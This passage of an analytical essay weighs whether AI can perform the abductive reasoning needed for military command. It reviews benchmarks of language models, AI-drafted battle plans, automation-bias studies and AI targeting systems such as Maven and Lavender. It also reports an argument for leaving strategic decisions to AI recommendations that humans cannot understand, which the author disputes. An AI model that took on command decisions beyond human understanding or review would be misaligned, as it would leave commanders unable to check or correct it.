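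But they also accept that a model may produce the same hypothesis as a human, and that its different way of reasoning may then not matter to the hypothesis itself. A commander who hears "check the dam" in time does not need to know whether the suggestion came from real abduction. They recommend using models to generate hypotheses for people to test, which is close to what Hunter and Bowen say machine learning can't do.

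The label "narrow AI" has dated as well. By late 2026 a single model can write software, prove theorems and design proteins, so it is hard to describe as built for particular tasks. In 2023 Hunter and Bowen described general AI as science fiction and, citing Larson, said that no known research programme could lead to it. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected general AI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which does not yet exist, but several large companies now have research programmes that they expect to lead to it.

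### Testing language models on abduction

The simplest tests involve choosing which of two explanations better fits a short story. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the second is correct. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) reports that an early language model chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time and people 91.4 per cent. Its own test of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, gave 86.2 per cent.

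Models and people also tend to fail on the same items. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 items from this test to eight models and 120 people. Each person answered 40 items and was told to be quick as well as accurate. People averaged 78.8 per cent overall. They scored 48.7 per cent, about what guessing would give, on items that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6 per cent on items that at least three-quarters of the models got right. The models also generally reasoned at greater length on items that took people longer.

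Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning, since a model that had memorised the test should have scored close to 100 per cent. This inference is reasonable, although some of the shared errors may come from items whose official answer is doubtful.

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, ruled out memorised answers by inventing worlds of imaginary creatures. They hid some of the facts about each world and asked models for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. For example, if every wumpus is cute, hairy and slow, and Amy is all three, a model might guess that Amy is a wumpus. With one hidden fact and the simplest hierarchy of creatures, all seven models scored above 80 per cent. With several hidden facts, adding a second level to the hierarchy lowered almost every model's score from above 80 per cent to below 50.

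The stronger models in the test, GPT-5.4 and o3, often found hypotheses that covered all the observations but weren't the simplest. Some errors were crude, such as turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats". Further training on such puzzles raised a small model's score by 11 points on the easiest hierarchy but by only 1.5 on the hardest. Hunter and Bowen could fairly cite this as a case where more data helped little, although one short round of training on one small model can't show much about scale.

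*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison, tested eight models on 27 datasets. The models were much worse at proposing explanations than at recognising them, which fits the view that generation is the hard part of abduction. On the short stories, the average score fell from 84.5 per cent when models chose between explanations to 38.2 per cent when they wrote their own. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because another model marked the written answers against a reference explanation and may have rejected good answers that differed from it.

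In the task closest to military intelligence, Salimi and colleagues asked models who was behind a series of cyberattacks. Between 15 and 25 pieces of evidence arrived over four to six turns, and the model named a culprit after each turn. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, it named the same one every time. Only seven runs moved from a wrong first answer to a right last one, and the best model's final answers were right 44 per cent of the time. A staff officer who clung to a first guess like this as reports came in would be dangerous, though plenty of officers have done so. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning for this task, or minimised it where they couldn't switch it off, and they did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so better systems may well do better.

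Average scores for direct answers across all the tasks ranged from 25.4 per cent for the smallest model to 60 per cent for the best. Such a large gap would be odd if machine learning were simply the wrong kind of reasoning for these problems.

### Guesses that can be checked

Two results from the autumn of 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the claim that machine learning only extends old patterns. In October, AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reported that an engineer, Carter Church, had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode in six hours an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. Codebreaking depends heavily on abduction. The solver starts with a puzzling string of symbols, guesses what kind of cipher or which name would account for part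 of it, and sees whether the rest becomes readable. The models can't have memorized the solutions, because nobody had solved these ciphers before.

In November, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This example is less direct because a proof is a chain of deductions, but someone or something still has to guess which chain to try, and mathematicians had been guessing without success for more than 160 years.

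Hunter and Bowen's best reply is that answers to both problems could be tested. A wrong guess about a cipher usually produces gibberish, and a computer can check every step of a proof. The solver can therefore fail thousands of times in private and keep the one guess that works. Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* describes this as brute-forcing abduction and suggests that it helps explain why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and coding. A commander who pursues the enemy off the ridge gets one attempt, in which people will die and the enemy will react.

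This reply is good, but it concedes much of the original argument. It accepts that machine learning can produce something that serves the same purpose as abduction, and it attributes the difficulty to a lack of feedback, which varies from case to case. A machine could suggest the dam, and a drone could be sent to check. The enemy's intentions are much harder to check, because he can hide them and can change his mind after the drone has left.

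Human commanders get the same poor feedback. Few fight in more than one or two big wars, and a general who pursues and wins may never find out whether the enemy had been routed or was withdrawing anyway.

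## What the authors leave to AI, and how armed forces have used it in command

Hunter and Bowen accept that armies can use AI, but they rule out leaving command decisions to it. In the abstract of *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* they allow it a "limited utility in command", and the topics of their May 2025 interview with Angry Planet included "The very real military uses of AI". Software that sorts images, translates intercepted messages or predicts engine failures can help a force without deciding what the force should do, so their argument is no reason to object to it.

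The line is harder to draw for weapons. Israeli forces used Microsoft's AI in Gaza to sort data, translate Arabic and pick targets, according to the notes to the interview, which also class targeting as a command decision. If that is right, Hunter and Bowen could accept the sorting and translating but not the picking of targets. Ahmad, who restates their case in The Forge, is less strict. He thinks AI suits automated weapons, radars and missile guidance because it works well in stable conditions. Under Hunter and Bowen's argument, a missile could steer itself towards a ship, but an officer would have to choose the ship.

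### Why tactics gets no exception

Hunter and Bowen criticize Aycock and Glenney for granting AI some tactical sense, saying that the two do not "assess the logical basis of AI decision making". Their objection is to the kind of reasoning AI does, so it applies to small fights as well as to long-term, political strategy. A lieutenant whose patrol finds a usually crowded street empty needs abduction as much as a general does.

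Small fights are far more common than wars. An army may clear hundreds of buildings in one campaign and learn within minutes whether each attempt worked, so induction should get further in tactics than in strategy, even if it can't do everything. Navies already leave the firing to machines in one narrow case. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would be too slow. Hunter and Bowen could answer that the captain made the command decision by switching the gun to automatic. That seems right, but one command decision can then cover many later shots that nobody decides on individually. Much of the argument about AI targeting is over how much a single decision can cover.

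### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whose 2022 article Hunter and Bowen cite repeatedly, divide the work between people and machines differently. They treat machine learning as an easy way to make predictions, by which they mean using data to fill in missing information. A prediction is of little use until somebody decides what matters. If a vehicle is probably a missile launcher but might be a bus, someone has to decide how bad it would be to hit a bus and how bad to let a launcher go. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this judgement and give it to people. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, so they expect AI to make people more important in war. They accept automated decisions where the data are good and people can say in advance what they want, as in much routine administration and supply.

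Hunter and Bowen go further, partly because they use "judgement" in a broader sense. They write that command requires several kinds of inference and "the good judgement to know when to use each one", in a passage that Barry and Wilcox quote in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* (2025). In Goldfarb and Lindsay's account, an officer judges what an outcome is worth, whereas Hunter and Bowen's officer also judges how to think about the situation, including whether past cases are any guide to it. A general therefore can't just state his values and leave prediction to a machine, because someone has to notice when prediction is the wrong method.

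James Johnson worries more about consequences. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he doubts that armed forces can contain the strategic effects of tactical decisions made with AI support, because the line between a machine's prediction and a person's judgement blurs when people use these systems. For example, a system might rank forty possible targets, and a tired officer might look only at the top five. The ranking reflects a view of what matters that nobody in the room chose. If one of the five turns out to be a foreign embassy, a tactical strike on it would cause a diplomatic crisis.

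Johnson's objection could still hold if machine reasoning improved greatly, since two sides with excellent machines might escalate faster than their leaders wanted. Hunter and Bowen's objection depends on machines being unable to do abduction, so it would no longer hold if they became able to.

### Plans drafted by machine

Military researchers had trained artificial commanders before language models could draft plans. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that these commanders significantly outperformed both human and doctrine-based baselines in a "partially realistic" mission. They learned entirely from experience in the simulator, without built-in expert knowledge. Like AlphaGo, they had a fixed goal and many practice games.

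In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, of the US Army's research laboratory, tried a language model instead. Their system, COA-GPT, drafts courses of action within seconds from military doctrine and a description of the mission in words and images. The commander comments on a draft, the system revises it, and the commander approves or rejects the result. In a militarized version of the computer game StarCraft II, COA-GPT did better at the mission than programs trained by trial and error, though its forces took heavier losses. South Korea is working on the same problem, and a researcher at its Agency for Defense Development contributed to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026).

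The US Air Force has compared machine plans with human ones. In a 2025 trial, software took about ten seconds to produce courses of action and offered roughly thirty times as many as human teams did, although Major General Robert Claude said that not all of them were viable. The Air Force reported that in a later round, 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent for the human teams, who took about 19 minutes. This comparison somewhat favours the machines, because it sets the best program against all the human teams, and a viable plan need not be a good one. Still, the result counts against the view that machines can't draft usable tactical plans. Hunter and Bowen's remaining defence is that people had already decided what the problem was.

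### What happens to the staff

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two US Army exercises from July 2025. The officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. Early in a Pacific wargame at the Army War College, one team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team saw the flaw half an hour into the game, but one member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost.

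In the other exercise, student strategists had to work out an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and neither did the students' proposals or Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf see this as a failure of abduction, a form of reasoning they say machines are incapable of by design.

The Taiwan case is too weak to support that conclusion, because the students missed Taiwan too, and people can reason abductively. GPT-4o's training data surely included plenty of text about Taiwan, so the omission may only mean that it gave a poor answer that day. It was also an old model by the time the article appeared. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal". They also cite *Neocentaur* for their claim about abduction, and *Neocentaur* draws on Hunter and Bowen, so the claim is not independent support for Hunter and Bowen's argument.

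The wargame is more worrying, because the team knew the plan was flawed and one member still trusted it. An operations officer in an Army division told Barry and Wilcox that staffs short of people or experience often find it easier "to edit than create". Barry and Wilcox also cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 office workers, in which generative AI shifted people's effort from gathering information to checking it. A staff that edits a machine's plan starts from the understanding of the problem built into that plan. If Hunter and Bowen are right that the hard part of command is finding the right explanation, it is a mistake for staffs to skip that work.

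Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult the machine, and stop using it whenever they no longer understand the plan. Barry and Wilcox also want software that gives the same answer every time to questions such as how long an infantry brigade needs to get from an airfield to its objective, and how much fuel it will burn on the way. A talented planner needs several hours to work this out. They would also keep some planning staffs away from purely generative tools that recommend courses of action.

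The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* adds a reason for drawing the line there. If software labels a vehicle as an enemy tank, somebody can in principle check the label, and engineers can retrain the software if it was wrong. A plan is much harder to check because nobody finds out how the rejected alternatives would have gone.

### Who follows bad advice

Automation bias means relying too heavily on automated advice, as the officer in the wargame did. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, means rejecting such advice when it deserves trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. The two groups were about the same age, and everyone had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's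 wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Only some of that advice was wrong, so these figures understate how persuasive bad advice was. Kahn and colleagues estimate that wrong advice misled cadets 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference.

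Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was the more common fault. I would not rely on that figure.

It appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the person had already given the right answer.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but telling aircraft apart by shape is classification, where Hunter and Bowen have the least reason to object to AI. The cadets were also not yet officers and risked nothing by being wrong. The study could not test whether people notice when the system omits something, which was the mistake in the Taiwan exercise.

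### Maven in the war with Iran

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Katrina Manson's reporting for Bloomberg, write that US Central Command used it extensively. It reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days this once took, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. On this account, people still made the decisions, but much faster.

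The public does not know how closely they examined each target. In late March, key details of the war were hidden from the public, and Bateman and Manson (2026) were still asking in the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* which military decisions the United States was automating.

Before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. If the output is similar, each of the 20 is responsible for about a hundred times as much of it. Many of the 2,000 may have mainly moved data between systems, which takes little judgement, but some could presumably have said that a building looked like the wrong target.

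Israel used Lavender to suggest people in Gaza as targets. Barry and Wilcox say that it was supposed to work under deliberate human oversight but became a way to offload the command decision. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders made their decision when they set the level, and it covered everyone the system later listed above it. This resembles the captain switching a ship's gun to automatic, though a civilian is much easier to mistake for a combatant than for an incoming missile.

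### Approving at speed

A commander who approves machine recommendations at this pace may still exercise judgement, depending mostly on whether he has the time and inclination to ask what else could explain the picture. Suppose a screen recommends pursuit to the commander facing the empty ridge and gives an 80 per cent chance of a rout. If he approves it in ten seconds, he has only agreed with an induction. If he sends a patrol first, he has used the judgement that Hunter and Bowen describe, and the machine may have helped by saving him time.

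The screen doesn't show him which recommendations need a patrol, and a system that is right 99 times in a hundred encourages him to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An enemy can exploit this, and *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* warns that adversaries may manipulate information to do so.

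Approving a recommendation can also feel less like a decision. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, warns that confidence scores and official procedures can act as "a kind of moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a strike was technically authorized but not really theirs. To counter this, it insists on commanders' responsibility, and it opposes a ban on military AI.

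### The case for delegating more

In War on the Rocks in September 2025, Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair argued that AI should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels because war is becoming faster and more complex. They expect that people often won't be able to understand its most decisive recommendations. Their argument is stronger than it may sound, because a commander who follows only the advice he understands will reject some advice that is better than his own thinking. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, expert commentators mistook one of its best moves for an error.

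Overruling a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports that industry figures and a retired senior British officer claimed at an Alan Turing Institute event that there is an ethical imperative to deploy military AI. RUSI's *Trust in AI* argues that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate, given how common and capable these systems have become.

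But advice that nobody understands needs a record of being right before anyone should trust it. AlphaGo had played a huge number of games before it played Lee, and engineers can test whether a radar system tells airliners from fighters. No comparable record exists for a machine's advice on whether to cross the 38th parallel. So the case for delegating to AI is strong when the task is identifying aircraft or stopping missiles, but much weaker for the strategic decisions that Hill and Blair also have in mind.

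The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won’t Replace the General* (2025) is more cautious, for practical reasons. Its researchers reviewed the literature on British battlefield command and interviewed defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. The problems they identify include the limits of the technology, legal accountability and the involvement of private companies. They expect AI to change command posts, operating concepts and even how soldiers see themselves, though not steadily. The title fits Hunter and Bowen's argument, but a general's job could change a great deal in these ways without anyone settling whether machines can do abduction.

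Most of these proposals assume that a person can communicate with the machine. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* describes commanders keeping control of objectives, rules of engagement and execution, while systems assess the situation and generate options. An enemy can break this arrangement by jamming the link to an autonomous weapon. If the weapon is designed to stop when it loses the link, jamming is an easy defence against it, and if it is designed to continue, it follows instructions that somebody wrote without knowing what it would encounter.
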